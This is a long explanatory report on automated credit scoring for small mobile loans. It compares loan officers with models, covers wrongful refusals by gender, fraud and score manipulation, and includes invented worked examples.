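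- **Personal ties and targets hurt.** Officers did worse with borrowers from their home town, with applications from remote areas where they could rarely check on field staff, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These losses were 0.6 to 1%.
- **Distrust of the model and tiredness also hurt.** Officers did worse when they asked again for records the model had already processed, when a borrower had loans elsewhere, at peak hours and around national holidays. These losses ranged from 0.2 to 1.5%.

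In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on how well their loans performed. After that, soft information became more valuable, and personal ties and targets did less damage, but distrust and tiredness did more damage. These patterns come from the lender's records rather than an experiment, so other changes that year could have contributed.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 firms that let business customers pay later. All the firms used the same scoring platform, and a random half got a slider to raise or lower the credit limit the model recommended. The firms with the slider did better on subsequent payments and credit scores, but the improvement in credit risk came only from private customers with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no clear difference for other customers. Where several suppliers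 competed for a customer, firms with the slider took on worse risks, although their sales orders also grew.

Market traders are as hard to assess from public records as the customers for whom discretion helped. But the suppliers could get to know their customers by doing business with them, whereas a mobile lender's reviewer has usually never spoken to the applicant.

Lu and Zhang ran an experiment with a large Asian microloan company to find out what a reviewer needs to improve on a model's decisions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, they varied how much information reviewers had and whether reviewers also saw an explanation of the model's prediction. Reviewers cut the default rate significantly below that of the model alone only when they had both a large amount of information and an explanation. Lu and Zhang found that the combination made reviewers rethink the case and notice facts they had overlooked,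 some of which revealed a mistake by the model.

Lu reports a similar pattern from another field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and people improved on it in a few cases. Seeing the reasons for a recommendation didn't make them disagree much more often, but it helped them notice when those reasons contradicted each other. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, though reviewers who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

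Both experiments suggest that a skilled reviewer can help if the lender gives them a full file, a clear explanation and enough time, which a clerk who sees only a name, an amount and a score does not have.

### Officers and software in the pandemic

The American car-loan experiment ended before the pandemic, so it did not test its model during a sudden change in the economy. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human decisions on American car loans before and after Covid-19 arrived. Some lenders automated many more decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below those scores. Before the pandemic, automated loans and those approved by people performed about equally well. After it began, the automated loans defaulted more often.

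The human underwriters had become more careful, making smaller loans for shorter periods, while the software lent much as before. Khoei suggests that the underwriters could anticipate layoffs and knew that credit scores looked too good while lenders were letting people postpone payments. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on loans made by humans, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

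Lenders that used both automatic and human review sent only slightly more applications to people during the pandemic, because their staff were busy and hiring took time. A mobile lender with no loan officers would find it even harder to set up human review during a crisis.

A lender that approves loans automatically could still react to a worsening economy. With 30-day loans, it would see missed payments within weeks, and a manager could lower every credit limit the same day. This would use human judgement about the economy without anyone reading individual applications. However, staff who phone traders might hear that a market had closed before the missed payments began.

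### Why a sign-off may not be a check

A lender can truthfully claim that a person approves every loan even if that person never examines one. Suppose a reviewer sees the repayment score before she opens the file. She can agree with one click, but she has to write a reason to disagree. She can blame the score if she agrees and the borrower defaults, but the mistake is hers if she disagrees and is wrong. With hundreds of files waiting, she may follow the score without reading the file.

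A loan officer who approves every loan the software approves would have a good record. If 8 of every 100 of these borrowers default, she is right 92% of the time without reading any applications. The lender makes the same loans and has the same defaults as before, but also pays her salary.

At BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans averaged less than US$1,300, a committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two colleagues decided on applications. For one random group of applications, the score was in the file from the start. For another, the committee recorded a provisional decision first, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

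In both groups, committees settled more cases themselves instead of passing them to a senior manager or sending the officer back for more information. In the group that decided first, 75% of this increase came before anyone saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting the score gave committee members a reason to make better use of what they already knew. Default on the approved loans didn't change, though a later version of the study, *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, reports that lending became more profitable.

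A lender can use the same arrangement to detect reviewers copying the score, though the researchers weren't testing for that. If reviewers record a decision before they see the score, the lender can count how often they change it afterwards and check whether the changes are improvements. It can also include test files with deliberately wrong scores and no real loan attached, to identify reviewers who accept scores without checking them.

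Reviewers don't always follow the system's recommendation. Staff at the African bank approved 63% of the applications that the system had marked for refusal, and one officer at the Chinese lender said that more than ten years' experience gave officers better judgement than the model. People may also follow advice selectively. Jung found that loan officers with a generative AI assistant were more likely to accept its suggestions to approve low-quality loans when the applicant had a man's name. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial that would randomly assign an AI adviser to bank officers, partly to learn when they follow or ignore its advice.

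In experiments with commercial bank loan officers, *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) found that strong rewards for performance led to more careful screening and more profitable lending, but delaying the reward weakened the effect. A mobile lender can reward its reviewers with little delay, because it knows within about two months how a 30-day loan turned out.

### What a review has to prevent

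Even a careful reviewer may cost more than she saves. Take the invented loan of KSh 2,000, which earns the lender KSh 160 if the borrower repays and loses KSh 1,740 if she defaults. Suppose a review costs KSh 100, enough for a short phone call but not for a visit. Reviewing 100 applications then costs KSh 10,000. If the reviewer never turns away anyone who would have repaid, the number of defaults she must prevent is

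10,000 / 1,740 = 5.7.

At a default rate of 8%, only 8 of the 100 borrowers would have defaulted, so the loan officer must catch about 72% of them. None of these studies shows a reviewer catching close to that share.

On a KSh 20,000 loan with the same terms, a default loses KSh 17,040, so the reviewer needs to prevent only 0.6 defaults per 100 applications to cover the cost of review. A phone call that has no realistic chance of paying for itself on the small loan could easily do so at this size.

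A reviewer will also refuse some people who would have repaid. At the African bank, the extra refusals seem to have turned away nearly three good payers for each late payer. If a reviewer of the KSh 2,000 loan refuses three repayers for each default she prevents, the lender gives up KSh 480 in profit to save KSh 1,740. She would then have to prevent 7.9 of the 8 defaults for the lender to break even. The refusals would cost the lender even more if lost profit from repeat loans were counted.

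Counting borrowers' losses can change the answer in favour of either the loan officer or automatic approval. The table adds invented amounts for what a borrower loses by defaulting, and KSh 500 for what she loses when the lender wrongly refuses her.

| Loan and losses counted | Defaults to prevent per 100 applications if no repayer is refused | If three repayers are refused per default prevented |
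|---|---|---|
| KSh 2,000, lender's losses only | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| KSh 2,000, default also costs the borrower KSh 1,000 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| KSh 2,000, default also costs the borrower KSh 3,000 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| KSh 20,000, lender's losses only | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If default costs the borrower KSh 3,000, a good reviewer of the small loan might be worth paying for, though little of the benefit would appear in the lender's accounts. If default costs the borrower KSh 1,000, an imprecise reviewer can't break even, because she would have to prevent 13.2 defaults when only 8 occur. She wrongly refuses three people for each borrower she protects, and the harm to those three outweighs the harm she prevents.

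A reviewer could also look for good borrowers among the people the software refuses. Each one she finds earns the lender KSh 160 on the first loan, so to cover the cost of the review she would need to find 63 in every 100 files without approving any defaulters. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant KSh 500, and that loss is counted too, finding 16 would be enough to justify the review. The lender would still lose money at 16, so it has little reason to offer reviews unless a regulator requires them.

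The experiments give some idea of what a reviewer might achieve. Suppose people could beat a mobile lender's model by 17%, the margin by which the Pakistani algorithm beat officers. They would prevent 1.36 of the 8 defaults, saving about KSh 2,400 per 100 loans of KSh 2,000. The lender could spend at most KSh 24 on each review. If a review cost KSh 100, loans would have to be larger than about KSh 8,600 for the savings to exceed the cost. The Chinese officers' average gain of 0.2% of the amount lent would be worth KSh 4 on a KSh 2,000 loan.

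Few of these studies concern loans close to KSh 2,000 (about US$15). The African bank's loans were about 40 times as large, and the American car loans were more than 1,000 times as large. A mobile lender may have a weaker model than the car-loan company, which would leave more mistakes for a person to correct, but it can spend far less per loan on finding them.

### Running the comparison on mobile loans

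Before it decides to do without loan officers, a mobile lender can run its own experiment by randomly assigning applications to three groups. In the first, software would decide alone. In the second, a reviewer would phone the applicant and decide without seeing the software's score. In the third, the reviewer would also phone the applicant and record a decision, but would then see the score with an explanation and make a final decision. Comparing the two decisions would show whether the score improved the reviewer's judgement or merely replaced it.

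To have a good chance of detecting a 17% reduction in an 8% default rate, the lender needs nearly 6,000 applications in each group. The calls would cost about KSh 600,000 (US$4,600) for each reviewed group. A smaller trial could easily miss a useful improvement or show one that was due to chance.

The lender should compare profit per 100 applications rather than default rates, because a reviewer can always reduce defaults by refusing more people. It should also approve a random sample of applicants in every group, so that it can estimate how many good borrowers are turned away.

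The reviewers' notes may be more useful than their decisions. If the trader explains that a large deposit was her brother's money, and similar explanations often turn out to matter, the lender can add a question about unusual deposits to its menu. Applicants might answer less honestly there than on the phone, so the lender would need to test whether the answers still predict repayment. If they do, software can use them in every later application at almost no cost.

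## Checking whether some groups bear more of the errors

Even if a lender's model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers, most of those mistakes may fall on one group of applicants, such as women, poorer people or those in remote districts. The lender can't prevent this just by leaving out data on gender and region, because the phone and payment records the model uses also differ between groups.

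### How a gap arises without gender in the data

People with few transactions are hard to tell apart, so a well-calibrated model gives them all a risk close to their average. If that average is 10%, a careful trader whose true risk is 3% gets a predicted risk of about 10%. A lender with the 8.4% cut-off from the earlier example would refuse her, along with nearly everyone else with few transactions. If the lender counted profit from later loans and raised its cut-off to 24.3%, it would approve them all, including those who can't repay.

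In many countries, women have thinner records than men. In Sub-Saharan Africa, women were 25% less likely than men to own a mobile-money account in 2024, according to GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled*. The gap was 43% in Togo and 12% in Senegal, while Kenyan women are as likely as men to have an account, according to CGAP's *Access to Agency*. Women who have accounts may also use them less. In a ten-country survey reported in GSMA's *Mobile Money accounted for $2 trillion in transactions in 2025*, female account holders were less likely than male account holders to have used their accounts in the past month, except in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

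An app lender may exclude more women than men before it scores anyone, because women are less likely to use mobile internet. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (Catalfamo, 2026) puts the gender gap in Sub-Saharan Africa at 10% for phone ownership and 26% for mobile internet use. ITWeb reports that the internet gap is 34% in rural areas and 21% in cities.

Some women have no record of their own. LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary of World Bank survey results, reports that 23% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries use a SIM card registered in someone else's name. The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025) shows that women are often less likely than men to have a SIM in their own name, and Daniel's *Women still behind men in mobile access and digital payments* reports that many women share a handset. If a woman's customers pay into her husband's account,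 her sales improve his repayment score. If he has an overdue loan on their shared number, the lender may refuse her because of it.

The same fact can also predict repayment differently in different groups, as Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*. One customer may have a low balance because money is short, and another because she keeps her savings in cash with a neighbourhood group. If most past borrowers were men, the model will score a low balance according to how men with low balances usually repaid.

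Past lending decisions can create a gap too, depending on what the lender trains the model to predict. A model trained to predict whether an officer would approve an applicant copies the officer's preferences. If the model predicts repayment, those preferences affect only which loans are in the data, and the result is harder to foresee. If officers approved few women, the model has few examples of women to learn from. But if they approved only exceptionally safe women, the model may rate other women too highly. If officers also gave women smaller loans, and the lender bases each new limit on the last loan, women's limits will stay low long after officers stop making the decisions.

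### Three checks

A lender can compare groups using three rates:

- The approval rate is the share of applicants the lender approves.
- The default rate among the approved is the share of borrowers who default.
- The wrongful refusal rate is the number of people the lender refuses who would have repaid, divided by everyone who would have repaid.

In an invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 900 in each group would repay within 30 days of the due date.

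| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model refuses | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, would have repaid | 260 | 115 |
| Applicants the model approves | 700 | 850 |
| Of these, default | 60 | 65 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 85% |
| Default rate among the approved | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 28.9% | 12.8% |

Women and men are equally likely to repay, but the model refuses more than twice as large a share of the women who would repay as of the men who would. The score is poor at separating good and bad risks among women. Of the women the model refuses, 13% would have defaulted, barely more than the 10% the lender would get by refusing women at random. Of the men it refuses, 23% would have defaulted. The lender could easily misread the first two rates, which it can calculate from its own records. It would see that it approves fewer women and that the women it approves default slightly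 more often, and might conclude that women are riskier and that the model is, if anything, too generous to them.

Without a random approval sample, the lender can't discover that it wrongly refuses women at a higher rate than men. Its records would look the same if only 94 of the 300 refused women would have repaid. The wrongful refusal rate would then be 12.8% for both groups, and the lower approval rate for women would reflect a real difference in risk.

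The sample doesn't have to be very large, because the lender already knows how many people it refused and only needs to estimate what share of them would have repaid. If it approved 60 of the refused women and 60 of the refused men at random, it could typically narrow the wrongful refusal rate to between about 27% and 31% for women and between about 11% and 14% for men.

The approval rate can also mislead if the lender counts only people who apply. In Uganda, 29% of men with mobile-money accounts received a mobile loan in the past month, compared with 16% of women, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Drove Mobile Money To USD 2 T*. The figures don't show whether fewer women applied or lenders refused more of them. A lender that scores customers in advance, as KCB does, should count everyone it scored, because people who know their limit is zero have little reason to apply.

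Approval rates can differ between groups even when the model makes no errors. If 95% of women and 85% of men would repay, a perfect model would approve a larger share of women than men without refusing anyone who would have repaid. The wrongful refusal rate is therefore the best of the three measures for showing who bears the model's mistakes, though it doesn't count people harmed by wrongful approvals.

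The lender should run the same checks for other groups. Poverty is a stronger barrier than gender to owning a phone or an account, as Cyprus Mail reports in *Smartphone growth fuels global expansion of digital finance* (2025). In Kenya, where women and men are equally likely to have mobile-money accounts, a lender might find larger gaps between rich and poor districts than between women and men. The lender should choose the groups in advance, because among 20 comparisons, one may well look unusual by chance.

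### Automatic offers at a Peruvian bank

In 2012 and 2013, one of Peru's five largest commercial banks tried a psychometric test on small-business owners applying for loans. The test, taken on a tablet, measured personality, intelligence and integrity. The bank automatically offered a loan to everyone who scored above a threshold, and the score determined the amount. For applicants who scored below it, a loan officer visited the business, the bank checked the owner's credit bureau score, and the officer had more freedom over the size of the loan. The loans averaged US$1,854 and ran for up to 18 months.

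*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) compared applicants who scored just above the threshold with those just below it.

| | Just below: loan officer | Just above: automatic offer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer from the bank | About 80% of men and women | All |
| Took out a new loan within six months | 48% of men, 28% of women | 54% of men, 55% of women |
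| Size of women's loans compared with men's | About 45% smaller | About 19% smaller, but not statistically significant |
| Had overdue debt two years after applying | 12% of men, 6% of women | 7% of men, 1% of women |

The officers offered loans to women as often as to men, but women were less likely to take one and borrowed less. A check of approval rates alone would have missed this. Arraiz and colleagues conclude that officers probably offered women smaller loans, which fewer of them thought worth taking. Women were less likely than men to have overdue debt, so a higher risk of default doesn't explain the difference.

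The evidence on loan size is weaker than the evidence on how many women borrowed. The paper reports a 61% gap in loan size between men and women below the threshold, but this is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to about 45%. The estimate comes from only 187 borrowers, and the change in the gap at the threshold isn't statistically significant. The amounts also include loans from other lenders, because many applicants used the bank's offer to get loans elsewhere. The bank supplied the size of only 60 of its own loans in the comparison, and among these the gap wasn't statistically significant on either side of the threshold.

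The bank's officers may also have been unusually biased. Arraiz and colleagues found no gender gap in the applicants' earlier borrowing. They suggest that the officers' inexperience may have contributed, since the bank had made few small-business loans before the pilot and other studies have found more gender bias among inexperienced officers.

The main limitation for a mobile lender is that the Peruvian software never refused anyone. It only offered loans to people with high scores and left the rest to officers. The study is therefore good evidence that automatic approval can prevent officers from treating women differently, but it doesn't show whether a score based on phone records would wrongly refuse more women than men. The test also didn't depend on an applicant's payment history, so a thin record couldn't lower her score. Some American studies that Arraiz and colleagues cite found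 that automation reduced racial discrimination in lending, but others found no reduction among lenders that use algorithms.

### A model trained on biased decisions

The micro-lender that Hu and colleagues studied, which made loans of about US$450 in an Asian country, had the opposite bias. From January 2015 to September 2017, its staff decided on every application without a model, and they favoured women, who made up fewer than one in five applicants.

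Many people applied several times, which let the researchers separate two kinds of bias. Staff initially believed men were worse risks, but this belief mattered less once they saw how a particular man repaid. They also preferred women, however well a man had repaid.

For one month, the lender had also approved every applicant, so the researchers knew which of those people repaid. They counted a loan as defaulted when it was at least 90 days overdue. They simulated the staff's decisions on these applicants, with and without the two biases. Then they trained a gradient boosting model twice, first on the loans the staff had approved and then on the loans that unbiased staff would have approved. Some of those loans had no known outcome, so the researchers filled it in from similar borrowers.

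The table shows how much more often each method approved women who would repay than men who would repay. The men were wrongly refused more often by the same margin.

| Who decides | With the staff's biases | With both biases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Model | 7.5 points | 5.6 points |

The model had a smaller gap between men and women than the staff whose decisions it was trained on. Removing the staff's biases from the data narrowed the model's gap further, but about three-quarters of it remained, so most of it must have had another cause. Part of the cause may be that women generally repaid better than men at this lender. A model that associates better repayment with being a woman, or with facts correlated with being a woman, will give men lower scores, including many men who would repay.

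Bias also cost the lender money. In the simulation, expected profit was 11% higher with the model than with the staff, and it rose another 4% when the training data was free of the staff's biases. The published version, *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), attributes the gains from removing bias to approving more men who repay.

The model's gap was 6.9 points for new applicants but only 2.1 points for repeat applicants, whose repayment history was better evidence than their gender. Hu and colleagues suggest using staff trained to avoid bias for new applicants and a model for repeat ones. But their simulation removes the staff's bias completely, which real training is unlikely to do. For loans of a few thousand shillings, staff review would also usually cost more than it saved. A mobile lender can still use the finding by running the three checks separately on first-time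 borrowers.

In both studies, the gender gap was smaller when software decided. The Asian study shows that some of the loan officers' bias can remain in the model's training data even after a lender removes the officers. Having officers check the software could reintroduce bias, since the loan officers in Jung's study followed an AI assistant's advice more readily when a weak applicant had a man's name. However, a lender can correct a model's bias for everyone at once, but must change each officer's habits separately.

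A lender that compares software with reviewers in an experiment can determine whether either method wrongly refuses women or men more often among its own applicants by calculating each group's wrongful refusal rate under each method.

### What it costs to close a gap

The simplest remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each group. If women with a predicted risk of 10% actually default at 7%, the lender can lower their predicted risks to match. Doing this reliably takes many loans from each group, because in a sample of 300, a true default rate of 10% could easily appear as anything from 7% to 13%. Separate calibration also doesn't improve the ranking within a group. If a score barely distinguishes women who will repay from women who will default, correcting it may move most of them above or below the cut-off together.

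Better data can improve the ranking. The lender could accept records of bill payments or savings-group contributions, or give people with thin records a higher chance in the approval lottery to learn more about how they repay. Collecting and checking extra records costs money, and applicants have to give up more privacy. Approving more people with thin records means more defaults at first. Data from an app could also improve men's scores more than women's, because women are less likely to own a smartphone. The gap is 13% across low- and middle-income countries, according to Catalfamo.

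The most direct remedy is a more lenient cut-off for the group with more wrongful refusals. In the example, the lender could match the men's rate of wrongful refusals by approving another 167 women, of whom 145 would repay and 22 would default. This assumes that these women default at the average rate for refused women, though those closest to the cut-off would probably default less often. With the invented loan size of KSh 2,000, the lender would lose about KSh 15,000 on these loans alone. If each woman who repaid brought in another KSh 400 from later loans, the lender would instead gain about KSh 43,000.

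The change would also leave 22 more women in default and raise the default rate among approved women from 8.6% to 9.5%, compared with 7.6% for men. Closing the gap in wrongful refusals would therefore widen the gap in default rates. The lender could instead equalise wrongful refusals by refusing more men, but this would harm men without helping any women.

Separate calibration and separate cut-offs use an applicant's gender to decide on a loan, which may be illegal. Peru prohibits gender discrimination in lending, as Arraiz and colleagues note, and the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex. Kenya's constitution prohibits both direct and indirect sex discrimination. A Kenyan lender could therefore face a complaint from a man if it sets a stricter cut-off for men, or from a woman if it uses a single cut-off that wrongly refuses far more women than men.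 The lender should take legal advice before choosing either approach.

A lender can offer a very small first loan, perhaps KSh 500 instead of KSh 2,000, to anyone with a thin record, without using gender in the decision. Women would benefit more wherever they are more likely than men to have thin records, and each repayment would give the model better evidence for the next decision. But the fee on such a loan might not cover the cost of making it, and the offer wouldn't help a woman whose payments are all in her husband's account.

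## Preventing fraud, manipulation of scores and overlapping loans

A repayment score is useful only if the applicant is who she claims to be, her records show how she normally behaves, and the lender knows what she already owes. Otherwise, the lender can approve a bad loan even when its model works as it did in testing.

### Loans the named borrower never asked for

An impostor can have an excellent repayment score because the score describes the person he is impersonating. Identity fraud is the most common scheme against mobile-money users, according to GSMA findings reported in *Mobile money loans dominate Kenya's credit market as fraud bites* (Naliaka, 2026).

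The most widely quoted Kenyan fraud figure comes from TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection. In 2025, 4.5% of attempts to create an account in Kenya were suspected fraud, compared with 2.2% of logins and 0.9% of financial transactions, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya records Africa's highest digital fraud losses, third-party seller scams largest share*.

"Suspected" means that a business using TransUnion's tools flagged the attempt based on signals about the device, not that anyone confirmed a fraud. TransUnion advises readers in its *H1 2026 Update* (2026) to treat such rates as directional, because they change whenever businesses adjust their thresholds. Account creation includes loan applications and every other kind of sign-up. The 4.5% appears to cover all industries, including betting, where businesses flagged 15.6% of attempted transactions, according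 to Focus Gaming News' *Kenya online betting sector records highest digital fraud rate in 2025*. The rate for digital lenders alone could be higher or lower.

Most of the applicants a lender flags as possible impostors may be honest. Suppose 10,000 new customers each ask for a KSh 2,000 loan, and 100 of them are impostors. If an automatic check flags 90 of the impostors and 3.6% of the honest applicants, or 356 people, the lender has flagged 446 applications, about 4.5% of the total. About four in five of those are from honest applicants.

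If the lender refuses all 446 flagged applicants, it avoids losing about KSh 184,000 to impostors but gives up about KSh 57,000 in profit, assuming the honest applicants would all have repaid. If each wrongful refusal costs an honest applicant KSh 500, these applicants lose KSh 178,000 in total, but the lender still gains overall and has little reason to loosen the check. Phoning everyone flagged, at KSh 100 each, would cost KSh 44,600. Even if the calls cleared every honest applicant and no impostors, the lender would gain only about KSh 12,000 compared with refusing everyone, and nearly all the benefit would go to the applicants.

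A strict name check will probably also raise more false alarms for women than for men, because women are often less likely to have a SIM card in their own name. The Standard reports that Kenyan digital lenders are tightening their identity checks. A lender that does so should count how many of the applicants it blocks later prove their identity.

### Who pays for a fraudulent loan

Someone shouldn't owe a loan that a fraudster took out in her name, but the lender's records list her as the borrower. Until she disputes the debt, the lender may treat her like any other defaulter. The terms of her account may make her responsible for anything done with her PIN. If the lender accepts that the loan was fraudulent, it bears the loss or shares it with the phone company, depending on their contract. The lender therefore saves money by treating a fraud as an ordinary default.

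A victim may first hear of the loan from a debt collector. To clear it, she would normally need to ask the phone company to secure her account, dispute the loan with the lender in writing, and ask the credit bureau to correct her record. The lender may also want a police report. This could keep her away from her stall for days, so she might instead pay the KSh 3,270 she supposedly owes on a KSh 3,000 loan. A count of disputes will therefore miss some fraud.

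The lender has better evidence than she does, because it knows which device the request came from and where the money went. It should examine that evidence itself, and stop collecting and reporting the debt until it has finished. It can also phone a sample of people who repaid nothing on their first loan and ask whether they took it. In most of the defaults Carlson studied, the borrower had repaid nothing, and such records can't distinguish people who took the loan and didn't repay from people who never borrowed. If the lender leaves confirmed frauds in its training data as defaults, the model will learn to give low scores to people who resemble the victims.

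A loan officer who visited a trader's stall could compare her face with her identity card and ask the neighbours who she is. He would also notice if her husband was the one who wanted the money. A reviewer on the phone can do much less, because he may be talking to an impostor. Officers could also commit fraud themselves. Naliaka lists fraud by mobile-money providers' staff and agents among the industry's problems, and an officer who approves loans could invent borrowers. A lender that relies on visits therefore needs someone else to check that the customers exist.

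### Why a known rule loses its value

Some applicants use their real identity but change their behaviour to get a better score. If a lender rewards a habit because people who have it usually repay, and applicants learn or guess this, people who wouldn't repay start to copy the habit. It then no longer separates good risks from bad ones. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

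Changing behavior to raise a credit score isn't always dishonest or harmful. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, respondents named qualifying for a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving money in their mobile accounts. The extra savings may help them repay, but they still pose a problem for the lender because its model was trained on data from people who saved for other reasons.

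Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe the applicant's choice mathematically. Suppose each unit of some behaviour adds *w* shillings to her loan limit. Changing the behaviour by *d* units costs her ½*cd*² shillings in money and effort, so each further unit costs more than the last. If she values an extra shilling of credit at one shilling, her net gain is *wd* − ½*cd*², which is greatest when

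*d* = *w* / *c*.

An applicant changes her behaviour more if the reward is larger or if change is easier for her. If change were equally easy for everyone, all applicants would shift by the same amount and keep the same order. The damage comes from differences between applicants, as in this invented example.

| Applicant | Natural level | Difficulty of changing (*c*) | Level if each unit adds KSh 10 | Level if each unit adds KSh 2 |
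|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 20 | 10 | 21 | 20.2 |
| Bad risk | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |

At KSh 10 a unit, the riskier borrower ends up ranked above the safer one. At KSh 2, she has less reason to change her behaviour, and the safer borrower ranks first again. A lender can therefore protect a score by giving less weight to behaviour that some people can easily change. However, the score then makes less use of a habit that did predict repayment when nobody was trying to influence it.

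Lenders more often keep the rule secret and retrain the model as behaviour changes. Secrecy fails when people work out the rule, and retraining corrects a mistake only after the lender has made bad loans. Each round of retraining also takes at least 60 days if loans run for 30 days and count as defaulted 30 days later. In one of the researchers' simulations, retraining took about four rounds to come close to their own method, or about eight months at 60 days per round, and further rounds made the model worse. A lender could also drop every easily changed behaviour from the model, but it would lose useful information.

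### The experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested their method with 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as a lending app does. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards by mobile money instead.

The experiment had two stages. In the first, the researchers observed people's normal behaviour in some weeks and offered them random payments to change one behaviour in other weeks. This showed how readily people changed each behaviour. The researchers then built two kinds of model. The standard kind was a LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak predictors, and it ignored manipulation. The robust kind used the first-stage results to allow for how people would respond.

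In the second stage, participants could earn up to KSh 1,000 if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The characteristic, the kind of model and whether the participant saw the rule were chosen at random. Those who saw the rule got it in plain words, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The others knew only what the app was trying to guess.

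The table shows each model's typical error, the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them. The figures combine all the characteristics.

| Situation | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

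When people had no reason to change their behavior, the robust model's error was 8 cents (about 2%) higher than the standard model's. Once people knew the rule, the robust model's error was 11% lower. When the rule was secret, the two models' errors were too close to tell apart reliably.

Secrecy protected the models in the short run. When participants knew only the goal, about 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that lowered their reward, whereas about 75% were in the direction that raised it when they saw the formula. But the study was designed to limit what people could learn from one week to the next. Borrowers can apply many times and share what they learn with friends, so they would probably work out a secret lending rule faster than the experiment suggests.

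The percentages may not carry over to loans. The models were weak, with a typical error about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the robust model's advantage under disclosure could easily have been due to chance. Participants also kept whatever they earned, whereas a borrower who raises her limit has to repay the extra money. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be designed to account for manipulation, but it doesn't show how many defaults a lender would avoid by using such a model.

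### Explaining a refusal without giving away the formula

A robust scoring rule weakens a lender's argument that it can't explain refusals because applicants would use the explanation to raise their scores. In the Nairobi experiment, publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23% compared with keeping it secret, while publishing a robust rule instead raised error by only 9.3%.

Those figures are for publishing the whole formula with a calculator, which is far more than a refused borrower needs. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires "meaningful information about the logic" of an automated decision. A lender could also give refused borrowers the clear reasons Mutiso wants without publishing its formula. If the lender tells the trader that another company reports a loan of hers as 40 days overdue, she can check whether that is true. If it is, she can improve her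 record only by repaying, which is what the lender wants.

Reasons based on phone habits are harder to give. Applicants may be able to change a habit easily without becoming better risks, and the reason may mean nothing to them. The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen, and the paper's 2026 online appendix reports that focus group members struggled with decimals. A lender whose model combines hundreds of such habits might be unable to give borrowers an honest explanation they could use. This is a reason to prefer features such as repayment history, even if the model is slightly less accurate.

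Efforts to stop manipulation also harm honest applicants. If the lender treats any sudden change as suspicious, it may refuse a trader whose sales really doubled before Christmas. If it gives less weight to a behaviour that can be faked, applicants who really behave that way gain less from it in their scores. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, says that several lenders responded to manipulation by restricting lending, which also affects people who did nothing wrong.

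A loan officer could ask the trader why her sales doubled and look at her empty shelves. People can prepare for an officer's visit too. If he asks everyone the same questions, borrowers can tell their neighbours what to expect, but he has the advantage of being able to ask more when an answer surprises him.

### Three affordable loans that are unaffordable together

Overlapping loans can occur without any deception. Suppose the market trader again has KSh 5,000 left each month after her expenses. Three lenders each offer her KSh 3,000 for 30 days at a 9% fee, and each checks the credit reference bureau first.

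| Day | Lender | Other loans the bureau shows | Total she will owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | First | None | KSh 3,270 |
| Tuesday | Second | None | KSh 6,540 |
| Wednesday | Third | None | KSh 9,810 |

Two lenders each correctly calculate that a borrower with KSh 5,000 can repay KSh 3,270. But together the two loans require KSh 6,540, so she can repay only one in full and about half of the other. If the second lender had known about the first loan, it could have offered her KSh 1,500 instead, and she could have repaid both.

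The bureau can miss the earlier loans. If lenders report once a month, Monday's loan may not appear for weeks. If they report only overdue loans, it will not appear until the borrower has missed a payment, which is too late to prevent overlapping loans. Nor will it ever appear if the bureau leaves out loans of that size.

Innovations for Poverty Action found in Kenyan loan data that 96% of people with loans from several providers usually took them within 30 days of each other, so banks' monthly reports came too late to reveal the overlap. At the time of the analysis, which is undated, non-bank digital lenders weren't allowed to report at all. These rules may have changed since Kenya began licensing digital lenders.

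Estimates of how many people have overlapping digital loans vary widely. In the 2017 survey described by CGAP, 14% of digital borrowers, or more than 800,000 Kenyans, were repaying loans from more than one provider. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) puts the share with more than one digital loan at 62%. The two figures may measure different things, because a person can have several loans from one provider. One in six digital borrowers had used one loan to pay off another, according to Nation's *Easy digital loans drive Kenyans into multiple debt*.

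Innovations for Poverty Action also found that people with loans from several providers were more likely to default than people with several loans from one provider. Overlapping loans may have caused the extra defaults, or people already in trouble may have turned to more lenders. Better bureau data would help in either case, because the lender could reduce the loan or recognise the higher risk.

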